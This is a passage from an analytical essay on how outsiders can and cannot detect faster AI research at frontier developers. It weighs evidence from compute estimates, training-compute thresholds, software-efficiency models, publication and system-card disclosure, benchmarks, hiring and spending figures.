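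Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten times as much training compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and the best models gain 15 points a year. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it accounts for 6 of those points. Software accounts for the other 9, equivalent to an eightfold increase in compute. If training compute only doubles each year, it accounts for 3 points, and the software gain is equivalent to a 16-fold increase. Overestimating compute growth therefore leads to underestimating software progress, and vice versa.

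Developers rarely publish their training compute, and Epoch AI has had little data on closed frontier models since early 2025. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Overestimating every model by the same factor would not affect the estimated growth rate. But if outsiders overestimated recent models by more than older ones, they attributed some gains to growth in Anthropic's compute that came from its methods.

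Estimates of efficiency also depend on how performance is measured. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026 than before, while improvement in its capability scores had not sped up nearly as much. An analyst who used loss to measure efficiency would see a much bigger change than one who used benchmark scores.

Developers can make better estimates because they know how much compute each run used and can retrain old models for comparison. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), the researcher Tom Davidson mentions rumors of tenfold yearly gains. At that rate, effective compute in the example above would grow 25-fold a year instead of 15-fold.

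### What the chips are doing

Counting a developer's chips also doesn't show how it divides them among experiments, training runs and customers. If final training runs used a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, an outsider who knew the size of every final run would still have missed the other nine-tenths.

A developer can also change how it divides its compute without changing its buildings. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by the forecasters Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, describes an imaginary developer that uses about 66% of its compute to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. After a deliberate slowdown, the shares are 20% and 51%. Reversing the slowdown would more than triple the compute used for capability research while the developer's total compute stayed the same.

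OpenAI made a smaller change of this kind in August 2026. On August 7, preliminary evidence suggested that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, a level in the company's safety framework that calls for stricter controls. OpenAI moved the model into more secure computing environments. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that over the following week, the allocation of chips to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other classes rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

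These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute in the analysis, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Epoch's estimates of a data center's power are often wrong by 20% or more, so even someone watching every OpenAI site would not have noticed the drop. OpenAI had cut its most advanced models' compute by more than half, and outsiders know this only because the company published the data.

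According to The Next Web, OpenAI took the episode to show that compute is flexible, staying valuable as it moves to other uses. The same flexibility would let a developer quickly move chips to automated research. However, the data cover only one week and don't show whether the other models' extra compute went to equally useful work.

Anthropic has also begun to report how it allocates compute, with a snapshot in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). It plans to give independent evaluators access to internal data so that they can monitor such figures. Until that monitoring begins, outsiders have to rely on the company's own classification of its compute use.

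Even someone with full access to an AI developer would find it difficult to tell which work makes models more capable. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield say the boundaries are too fuzzy for any perfect measure. Safety research can produce a better training method as a by-product. Conversations with customers can become training data, so some of the compute that serves customers also contributes to the next model.

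Larsen and Dean propose that developers log every job's owner, chip type, chip-hours and code or data, and that an auditor check the totals. In the full version, they argue that a company could cheat this basic scheme by running work on outside chips or labeling capability research as something else. They think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%. Satellite images and spending figures provide none of the information in such a log.

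### Small training runs in large data centers

Analysts have often treated the size of a developer's largest training run as a rough guide to how capable its best model is. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) observed that ever larger training runs were making models more capable, and recommended training compute as a first filter for deciding which models deserve scrutiny. It also advised regulators to update the thresholds and use other measures alongside them. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 operations, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26.

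Kaplan's December statement weakened that link, because some Claude models that advanced the frontier took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said many took far fewer. Kaplan added that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run, even if it didn't limit the speed of its research.

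A run of that size is small for a modern data center. Even Colossus 1, which has a quarter of Colossus 2's compute, could do it in a little over five days at 40% utilization. At $2 per H100-hour, the chip time would cost about $70 million. That is less than 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

The run could also fit in a much smaller building. About 25,000 H100s would finish it in two months, again at 40% utilization. With as much compute per megawatt as Colossus 1, they would need roughly 31 megawatts. Training in 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit would double the power needed to about 62 megawatts. Epoch finds data centers hardest to spot below about 100 megawatts, and both figures are under that threshold.

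Even an outsider who knew the results of a pretraining run might misjudge the final model, because reinforcement learning adds capability afterward. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3, but it scored 137 on Anthropic's index, while o3 scored 149.

People disagree about how much Kaplan's statement changes. It covers most but not all of the year's released models, and it doesn't cover the three unreleased ones on Anthropic's charts. In backslashN's LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov thinks that Fable and probably Opus 5.5, like Mythos, could be among the exceptions. The models the statement covers would then include Opus 4.5 to 4.8. McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so the claim doesn't depend on leaving out reinforcement learning.

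Nesov's earlier estimate shows how far off a careful outsider can be. Nesov had estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s, partly by working backward from the prices customers pay. After the statement, Nesov revised the assumptions about the type of arithmetic, model size and how efficiently the chips run, and now guesses the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s.

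The commenter backslashN worries that most proposals for international agreements on AI depend on monitoring compute. One of them, Plan A, would have developers publish their algorithmic advances, on the assumption that every cluster large enough to use them would be monitored. If frontier models need much less compute than people thought, smaller unmonitored clusters could use the published methods too. Another commenter concludes that a pause under Plan A could not last as long as planned.

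Nesov thinks it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26. Monitors could watch for runs of that size today. But if the compute needed falls sixfold a year, which is Ho and colleagues' rate, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations now would take 5 × 10^25 in a year and less than 10^25 in two.

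Lower thresholds would catch more of these runs, but also many models that nobody is worried about. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. Kumar and Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 103 and 306 models would exceed that level by the end of 2028. Counting operations also requires records from the developer or the data center. Outsiders can't tell from construction whether a run used 9 × 10^25 operations or 2 × 10^26.

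### Whether software progress can sustain itself

An acceleration driven entirely by software would be the hardest kind for outside observers to see. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that this could happen. If AI systems could do all AI research and the number of chips stayed fixed, doubling software efficiency would let twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips. They would find further gains, which would allow still more researchers. But each gain would be harder to find than the last, so progress would speed up only if the extra researchers more than made up for the extra difficulty.

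Davidson expresses this condition with a number called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

r is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, but more time if r is below 1, in which case the acceleration fades. The table shows this in a simple model where research effort rises in line with efficiency and the first doubling takes six months.

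| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 months | 8.1 | 10.9 | 14.6 |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 6 months | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

In the bottom row, efficiency rises 16-fold in less than 18 months with no new chips, though real growth would eventually hit limits that this model leaves out.

All the uncertainty in the efficiency figures carries over to estimates of r. If research inputs grew fourfold a year, as OpenAI's total compute did in 2024 and 2025, a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would put r at about 1.3, and a threefold gain would put it at about 0.8. The choice of efficiency estimate alone could therefore determine whether the model predicts that progress will accelerate or slow down.

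Writers at Epoch AI and elsewhere have suggested that past efficiency gains exaggerate what software could do alone, because some methods help only a little in small training runs but a lot in large ones, and past runs kept getting larger. In an example invented by Davidson, a network design saves 10% at a small scale but makes training four times as efficient at a much larger one. A developer with a fixed number of chips could not scale up its runs to get the larger benefit.

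Davidson accepts the objection but thinks the effect is small. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. To remove the benefit of scale, the company could use the new methods to train a model with only 10^25 operations. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that one, the real efficiency gain is 2.5-fold.

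That correction lowers r by about a quarter, which would leave an r of 2 well above 1 but take an r of 1.3 to just under 1. Davidson guesses that companies measure efficiency every few months. If so, their training runs grow less between measurements, and the correction would be smaller. Davidson asks the companies to publish the comparison, which would settle the question.

### Whether experiments need more chips

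The argument for a software-only acceleration also assumes that AI researchers can keep making discoveries with a fixed supply of chips for experiments. If they can't, a developer would have to keep building data centers to speed up, and outsiders could see the construction.

One reason to doubt the assumption is that tests may need more compute as models grow. Epoch AI reports that the compute used in frontier training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, at least until early 2025. Suppose a test is informative only if it uses at least 1% as much compute as the full run. A developer with a fixed number of chips could then run only a fourth or a fifth as many tests each year as the year before, and would have to expand its compute four- or fivefold a year to run the same number.

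Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu looked for this effect in 2025, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their basic economic model suggested that researchers' labor could substitute for compute, which would make a software-only acceleration more plausible. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier AI models, the result reversed, and labor and compute had to increase together. The data aren't enough to determine which economic model is right, so the evidence is compatible with both a hidden acceleration and a visible one.

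At least for Anthropic, Kaplan's figures weaken the argument that ever larger tests are needed. If a full run takes 10^26 operations, a test at 1% of that size takes 10^24, or about 20 minutes on all of Colossus 2. If a developer's total compute grows much faster than the size of its training runs, it can run more tests every year. Greater efficiency also reduces the compute each test needs.

But Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need enormous amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Automation may also increase demand for chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company's researchers are running more experiments as they use coding agents more. Under the formula for labor and compute discussed earlier, research can speed up without more compute, but this gets steadily harder.

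So far the leading developers have not had to choose between better software and more chips. Anthropic spent only $433 million on compute in 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), and its spending has multiplied since. One would expect such growth if experiments need ever more compute, but also if sales are growing fast, because a company needs chips to serve its customers regardless of how its research is going.

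## What research papers still show

AI developers used to publish much of their software progress, which satellite images can't show. OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper gave the network's size and number of layers, the sources of its training text, and the compute used to train it. Rivals could work out roughly what OpenAI had done, and analysts could estimate how efficiently it had used its chips.

### From open methods to closed ones

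OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave test scores and described safety work at length, but left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Outsiders could see that GPT-4 scored far better than GPT-3, but couldn't tell how much of the gain came from better methods rather than more compute.

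DeepMind kept publishing for longer. It produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, according to an analysis by the search startup Zeta Alpha, cited by Sifted. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that this had changed. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that papers were being vetted more strictly, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary by Investing.com, says the new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers completely, including those with sensitive details of its Gemini models. These articles about the restrictions all rest on the same interviews, so they count as one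 piece of evidence.

Google has since moved further from open science. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Google was overhauling DeepMind's research strategy, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Most of the researchers who wrote the papers on AlphaFold, DeepMind's Nobel-winning system for predicting protein structures, had moved to other work within the previous year.

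The broadest measure of disclosure also fell. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they make public. The average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. The drop exaggerates the change in disclosure, because 55 of the indicators were new, only 9 stayed the same, and several became stricter. The list of companies changed too, and only 7 submitted their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. But some companies did disclose less. For example, AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

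The differences between companies' 2025 scores are more informative than the fall in scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model, such as data, compute and methods. IBM earned all 34. It estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for trying out training settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run, and $2 million for later training and experiments. The same breakdown from OpenAI or Anthropic would show how much of their spending goes to experiments. But even a perfect score would leave a large gap, because no indicator directly covers how much of the research AI does.

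In 2026 the large developers still published a lot, but little of it explained how they train models. In August, OpenAI's research index included items on a security incident, monitoring, new mathematical results, and two settings that help customers get higher scores from GPT-5.6. The pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published late in the year are more useful to an analyst, but they show only that training improved, not which changes improved it.

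### Which methods still reach print

A developer loses little by publishing a method that it has already replaced, or that rivals already know or don't need. It may even gain, since papers help recruit researchers who want credit for their work, and safety methods do more good if other companies adopt them. But publishing a method that makes the next model much cheaper to train would help competitors catch up. Outsiders are therefore least likely to read about the methods that matter most to the current pace of progress.

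In one Anthropic experiment, for example, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Outsiders know how many hours the agents worked and what the compute cost because the subject was safety. A similar account of agents improving Anthropic's pretraining would show rivals how to improve theirs.

Developers also choose which results to publish. In *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, Sherwood News reported that, according to researchers, DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Averaging DeepMind's published comparisons would give too favorable a picture of Gemini.

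An embargo also makes papers out of date by the time they are published. Like a delay before a model's release, an embargo of the same length hides more progress when research is faster.

The number of papers an AI developer publishes doesn't reliably show whether its research has sped up. AI makes papers quicker to write, which would raise the count, but it may also make methods more valuable and so increase secrecy, which would lower it. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred a secret American bomb program from the disappearance of fission papers. A similar disappearance of AI papers would be harder to interpret, because developers have commercial reasons to stop publishing whether or not their research has sped up.

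### Chinese developers publish more

The developers of China's leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, disclose more about how their models work. The table shows the share of points that five companies earned in three parts of the 2025 index. "Model information" covers a model's basic properties and architecture, the models it derives from, and the compute it needs to run.

| Developer | Data acquisition | Compute | Model information |
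|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 17% | 44% | 75% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 11% | 75% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Google | 33% | 11% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek scored points on compute for disclosing the length of the final training run, the hardware, who provided it, and how the company allocated compute internally. The high scores for model information are less impressive than they look, because anyone who downloads a model can inspect its architecture, so a company that has released the weights reveals little more by describing it. DeepSeek and Alibaba disclosed less than Google or Anthropic about data, which the weights don't reveal. Wan and colleagues class DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta as relatively opaque overall.

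Their index can't show whether Chinese openness is declining, because 2025 was the first year it included Chinese companies. That openness appears to have limits. Alibaba released Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, in September 2025 without publishing the weights.

Chinese papers also help outsiders estimate what American developers know. OpenAI and Anthropic can read DeepSeek's technical reports and use any method in them that works. Closed developers therefore know at least the best published methods, but outsiders can't tell how much more they know.

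### How far public evidence can go

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks public evidence is enough for a strong conclusion. In his May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research*, he put the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. Although he works at a frontier developer, he says his reasoning comes mainly from public papers and products. The essay combines many benchmarks of skills that AI research requires, including these three.

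| Benchmark | Task | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench | Resolve real issues in software projects | About 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (April 2026) |
| CORE-Bench | Reproduce a paper's results from its code | About 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench | Compete in 75 machine learning contests | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |

PostTrainBench is the closest of Clark's tests to a developer's real work. It has an AI agent train small open models to do better on benchmarks, then compares them with versions of the same models trained by expert staff. By April 2026, the best agents scored 25% to 28%, about half the 51% scored by the human-trained versions.

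Clark concludes from all this that AI can automate vast parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it. Clark is less sure about research and doubts that AI can yet invent radical new ideas. But Clark thinks most progress comes from making models bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so AI could still improve itself without such ideas, though more slowly.

The benchmarks are good evidence of capability and, if anything, understate it, since a developer's internal models are usually better than the ones outsiders have scores for. They are much weaker evidence for Clark's further claim that AI is "massively speeding up" the people who develop it. In April 2026, Greenblatt knew about the same kind of progress and still guessed that AI help made overall progress only 1.2 times as fast.

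Benchmark scores are consistent with both large and small speedups because they don't show how researchers spend their time. Suppose AI can instantly do everything in a researcher's job except choose which experiments to run. If choosing takes a fifth of the researcher's time, the researcher becomes five times as fast. If it takes four-fifths, the researcher becomes only 1.25 times as fast. The model's benchmark scores would be the same in both cases, and waiting for chips could reduce the gain further. Outsiders also can't use public papers to distinguish between two companies that have equally good models but use them differently. They need a company's internal records to measure its pace of research.

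### Results from models that nobody else can use

Developers have begun to publish what their unreleased models can do without saying how they made them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presents an internal model's attempts at ten research-level mathematics problems. That summer, the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results from an internal version of its next major model, Astra. Willison (2026), writing under the same title, pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many problems the model had failed to solve. That number matters because a model that solved ten problems out of ten would be far stronger than one that solved ten out of a thousand.

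The next case gave outsiders evidence unusually quickly. OpenAI began training a new internal model on August 28, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's account of what followed. On September 1, OpenAI heard rumors that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry million-dollar prizes. Because of the rumors and a "step change in performance of our internal model", it set AI agents to work on the open problems. On September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started, they proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for smoothly flowing fluids can break down in finite time. OpenAI published the proof three days later in its own *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), along with a computer-checkable version.

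The public therefore learned about this model's ability 11 days after training began, compared with seven months after training ended for GPT-4. Eight days is very short for a frontier pretraining run, so OpenAI may have started from a model it already had. Rivalry was also a large part of why the result came out so soon. Without the rumors, OpenAI might have tested the model on these problems later or waited longer to share the result.

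On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds more results from the same model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from about 4,000 problems. Nearly all the papers each came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, so the company didn't need enormous amounts of compute for each proof.

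These results also made part of Clark's essay outdated within five months. In one of Clark's best examples of AI creativity, a team used a Gemini model on about 700 problems and got 13 solutions, one of which the team found interesting. The team got one solution for every 54 problems, while OpenAI got one family of results for every 11. The problems were different, so the comparison is rough, but OpenAI's list included some of the hardest problems in mathematics.

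The October release set a minimum for what OpenAI's best model could do and showed roughly what each result cost to find, but it included nothing on how OpenAI had built the model. The sudden improvement could have come from a new training method, a larger training run, more reinforcement learning or research by earlier models, and the proofs would look the same in each case.

Secrecy about training can also make it hard to tell how much of a result came from the model itself. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using OpenAI's coding tool Codex and other tools. Willison reports that Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether the model had trained on their Codex sessions or had access to them. By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI denied that the model looked up user data but didn't answer a second question about training.

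Mathematicians have asked AI developers for more disclosure. AGMAI, an independent advisory group hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, received more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the group asks developers to stop testing advanced problems on private models, because it fears "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". If developers continue, the group wants them to publish the model's name, the prompts, the time and cost, and the number of comparable problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI drew on this advice in October, when it released figures for compute and attempted problems, and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. The recommendations would make a model's abilities much easier to judge, but they don't cover how the developer trained it.

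### System cards

For the largest developers, system cards have partly replaced papers, and they can contain evidence of research acceleration that a paper on methods would leave out. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview gave the date when staff got an early version, the results of a staff survey on productivity, and the company's estimate of the productivity gain needed to double the pace of progress. Anthropic has also given successive models the same test, which is to speed up training code, so outsiders can compare the results over time. Clark lists average speedups of 2.9-fold in May 2025, 16.5-fold in November 2025, 30-fold in February 2026 and 52-fold in April 2026.

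Cards give much less information about how a company made the model. Wan and colleagues found that cards generally omit even basic facts such as the model's size and architecture. The test results are also hard to check. Twelve of the 13 companies in the index published capability scores, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, and such overlap can inflate scores.

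Developers publish some model cards late. Fortune (2025) reported on April 9, 2025 that Google still hadn't published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a week after a spokesperson had called it "forthcoming". OpenAI had published its card for Deep Research weeks after launching the product. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments with the Gemini release (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Developers normally write a card for a model they are about to release, so a model that stays internal may never get one, even if it contributes a lot to the next model.

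## Hiring and staff movements as evidence

Hiring thousands of people is harder for a developer to hide than a model or a method. Job advertisements are public, many employees list their jobs on LinkedIn, and a company that wants to sell shares to the public has to disclose a great deal about itself. But when AI makes researchers more productive, a developer may want fewer of them or more, so its research staff may not shrink even as AI takes over their work.

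### Why the number of researchers can go either way

Suppose AI makes each researcher A times as productive while salaries stay the same. A given amount of research then costs 1/A as much as before, and the developer will probably want more of it. How much more depends on the elasticity of demand, e. When the cost falls by a factor of A, the amount of research the developer wants rises by a factor of A^e. Since each researcher now does A times as much, the number of researchers changes by a factor of:

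A^e / A = A^(e − 1)

If AI doubles productivity and the developer's elasticity of demand for research is 1.5, the developer wants 2.83 times as much research and needs 41% more people to do it. If the elasticity is 0.5, it wants only 1.41 times as much and needs 29% fewer people. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the same speedup leaves headcount unchanged.

Inferring productivity gains from headcount is no easier. A 41% rise in headcount could mean that productivity doubled and e is 1.5, or that productivity quadrupled and e is 1.25. AI could also have made no difference, with the company hiring more people because it had just raised a lot of money.

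The value of e depends partly on the bottlenecks that economists disagree about. Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of compute for experiments and values each further bit of progress equally. Greenblatt's formula, with its exponent of 0.55 on labor, then gives an e of about 2.2, and a doubling of productivity would lead the developer to employ 2.3 times as many researchers. If compute is a strict bottleneck, extra research labor is useless, e is 0, and the same doubling means the developer needs only half as many. An outsider who doesn't know which model is right can't predict whether higher productivity will raise or lower the number of researchers.

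### How many people the developers employ

Anthropic's numbers are the most reliable because they come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26 to prepare for selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives the headcounts from the filing. The best figures for 2023 are in Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. OpenAI's 2026 figures come from Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*, and Google DeepMind's figure comes from the website Claw Times, which credits Wired.

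| Developer | Date | Employees | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | Press report |
| Anthropic | Later in 2023 | 300 | Press report |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | About 940 | Company filing |
| Anthropic | September 30, 2026 | About 5,300 | Company filing |
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | Press report |
| OpenAI | Later in 2023 | 770 | Press report |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | About 4,500 | Press report |
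| OpenAI | End of 2026 | 8,000 | Reported plan |
| Google DeepMind | 2026 | About 3,000 | Second-hand press report |

The OpenAI figures for 2026 all seem to come from one March article in the Financial Times. Business Chief's estimate that reaching the target would take about 12 hires a day is just the planned 3,500 extra people divided by the 285 days left in the year. It also leaves out the hires needed to replace people who quit.

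Before Anthropic's filing, outside estimates of its staff differed more than threefold. Claw Times, writing after the Financial Times article, gave a figure of roughly 1,500 people and credited it to TechCrunch. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* gave roughly 5,000 around the start of June. If Anthropic's staff grew at a steady percentage rate between the two dates in the filing, the company had about 3,200 people in late March and 3,800 in early June. On that assumption, the lower estimate was about nine months out of date. The estimate for Google DeepMind comes from the same Claw Times article, so it may be equally out of date.

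Anthropic's staff grew about 3.5-fold in 2023, threefold in 2024, and at a rate of 2.7-fold a year after that. The slowdown may not be a sign of automation, because percentage growth usually falls as a company gets bigger. Growing from 85 people to 300 took 215 hires, while growing 2.7-fold from 5,300 would take about 9,000. The 2023 growth also shows that a developer can more than triple its staff in a year when AI can do little of its research.

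AI's help with research can't explain most of the recent growth in staff either. A doubling of productivity would account for all of Anthropic's hiring since the end of 2024 only if e were about 3.5, well above what Greenblatt's formula implies. Anthropic had reason enough to hire because its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier.

Hiring can speed up progress, which makes it harder to tell how much AI has contributed. If Anthropic's research staff grew 5.6-fold, as the whole company did, Greenblatt's formula implies that hiring alone, without AI help or extra compute for experiments, would make research about 2.6 times as fast and overall progress about 2.1 times as fast. The second figure is close to METR's estimate of the actual speedup. It probably overstates the effect of hiring, because many of the new employees don't do research and because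 the earlier pace of progress also depended on a growing staff. Outsiders other than METR had only the total headcount. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR saw the company's internal headcount data and still guessed that most of the acceleration was due to AI.

### Which jobs the developers are filling

Chan and colleagues would exclude business, marketing and legal staff from a headcount used to measure automation, along with anyone who builds products on top of existing models. They would also count each research team separately, since a company might automate pretraining work while its safety team grows. LinkedIn profiles allow only a rough version of this count, because researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic often share the title "member of technical staff".

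Job advertisements give more detail about roles. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter's analysis of openings at three developers, found that about 40% of openings at both OpenAI and Anthropic were in sales and related work. At DeepMind, 6% were in sales and related work and 36% were in research. Other parts of Google sell DeepMind's models, and those sales jobs don't appear in DeepMind's advertisements, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that DeepMind is more focused on research than its rivals.

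Sales also explain part of OpenAI's plan to reach 8,000 employees. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) connects the plan to a push to sell AI products to businesses, a market where OpenAI had been losing customers to Anthropic. Tetley's *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (2026) attributes the plan to competition with Anthropic and Google. A developer could automate much of its research and still double its staff to expand sales.

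A fall in junior research openings would be more informative than a change in total openings. Developers already measure automation against human staff. Chan and colleagues mention an Anthropic survey on whether Claude Opus 4.5 could completely automate a junior machine learning researcher. In OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement when its effect is like giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. If models reach these levels, a developer may stop hiring people for the same work.

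But junior openings can disappear for other reasons. Semafor describes a weak American job market in which many companies were cutting staff or pausing hiring, often citing AI. A developer short of chips might also prefer experienced people, who waste fewer experiments. Job advertisements are also a poor measure of hiring, since one advertisement can cover dozens of hires and a company can hire its interns without advertising more jobs.

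More openings for infrastructure and compute staff are even harder to interpret. A developer would need these staff to keep its clusters running for thousands of AI agents doing research, but also for millions of paying customers. Of the three developers, only DeepMind was advertising jobs in hardware and chip design, which makes sense because its parent company designs its own chips. The wording of an advertisement may be more useful than its category. An advertisement for someone to supervise agents that run experiments would be good evidence that a developer plans to use such agents, though it wouldn't show how much they speed up the work.

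### What pay can show

In 2025 Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million to lure researchers from rivals, according to Transformer. One such bonus would rent about 5,700 H100s for a year at $2 an hour per chip. An offer that large suggests Meta didn't expect AI to replace such people soon, or that it thought even a short lead was worth the price.

Large compute budgets can explain high pay for researchers even if no research is automated. OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 was reportedly $16 billion, so a researcher whose ideas made that compute 1% more productive would have saved the equivalent of $160 million. Few people may be able to do this. In the same article, Tom Davidson guesses that the number of top researchers behind the biggest innovations might be only in the "double digits". As compute budgets grow, these people become more valuable, whether or not AI helps them.

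Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the spread of researchers' performance, possibly using salaries as a measure. A widening spread could mean that AI tools help some researchers much more than others. But salaries can be misleading. Meta's offers widened the spread in pay in the same year that participants at the CSET workshop said AI helped mostly with engineering, and competition for a few famous people is enough to explain those offers.

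Average pay is no clearer as evidence. Anthropic's employee costs reached $1.7 billion in one quarter, or $107,000 per worker each month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That is about $1.3 million a year per person, but much of it is stock. Personnel costs in the first half of 2026 were almost six times those of a year earlier, with stock-based pay up by $1.9 billion and cash pay by $510 million. Anthropic attributed both increases to a larger staff. The rising value of its shares presumably also contributed, since stock pay rose almost four times as much as cash pay.

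### Spending on compute and on people

As AI takes over work from people, a developer should spend more on compute relative to salaries. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking this through compute's share of research spending, but they recommend this to companies and governments rather than to outsiders, who can't see research budgets.

Anthropic's filing now allows a rough version of this measure for the whole company. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure and $3.152 billion on personnel, so compute made up 74% of the total. Without the $1.9 billion rise in stock-based pay, the share would have been 88%. An outsider might take such a drop to mean that Anthropic was relying more on people, when the main change was in the value of their stock awards.

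The total also includes the chips that serve customers, so it rises with sales. The same problem affects compute per employee. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about 127 years of personnel costs at the early 2026 rate. A company might commit that much because it expects AI to do its research, or because it expects to sell a great deal of AI.

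Even an accurate figure for research spending might not reveal a large speedup, because the exponents in a formula like Greenblatt's fix the shares spent on staff and compute, however productive researchers become. If AI made researchers four times as fast, the developer would adjust both budgets and compute's share would stay at 45%. AI would raise that share only if AI assistants used a lot of compute, or if AI changed the exponents by taking over whole jobs that people used to do. A bigger training run could also raise the share, so Chan and colleagues suggest combining the share with data on how the developer uses its compute, to separate spending on AI assistants from spending on training.

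### Departures

Some of the best-known people in the field have left large developers to start companies. Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, all senior figures at Google or Google DeepMind, founded Discovery Loop. In a forecast of senior hiring at new AI companies, FutureSearch notes that Discovery Loop had one job posting, for a "small, in-person team".

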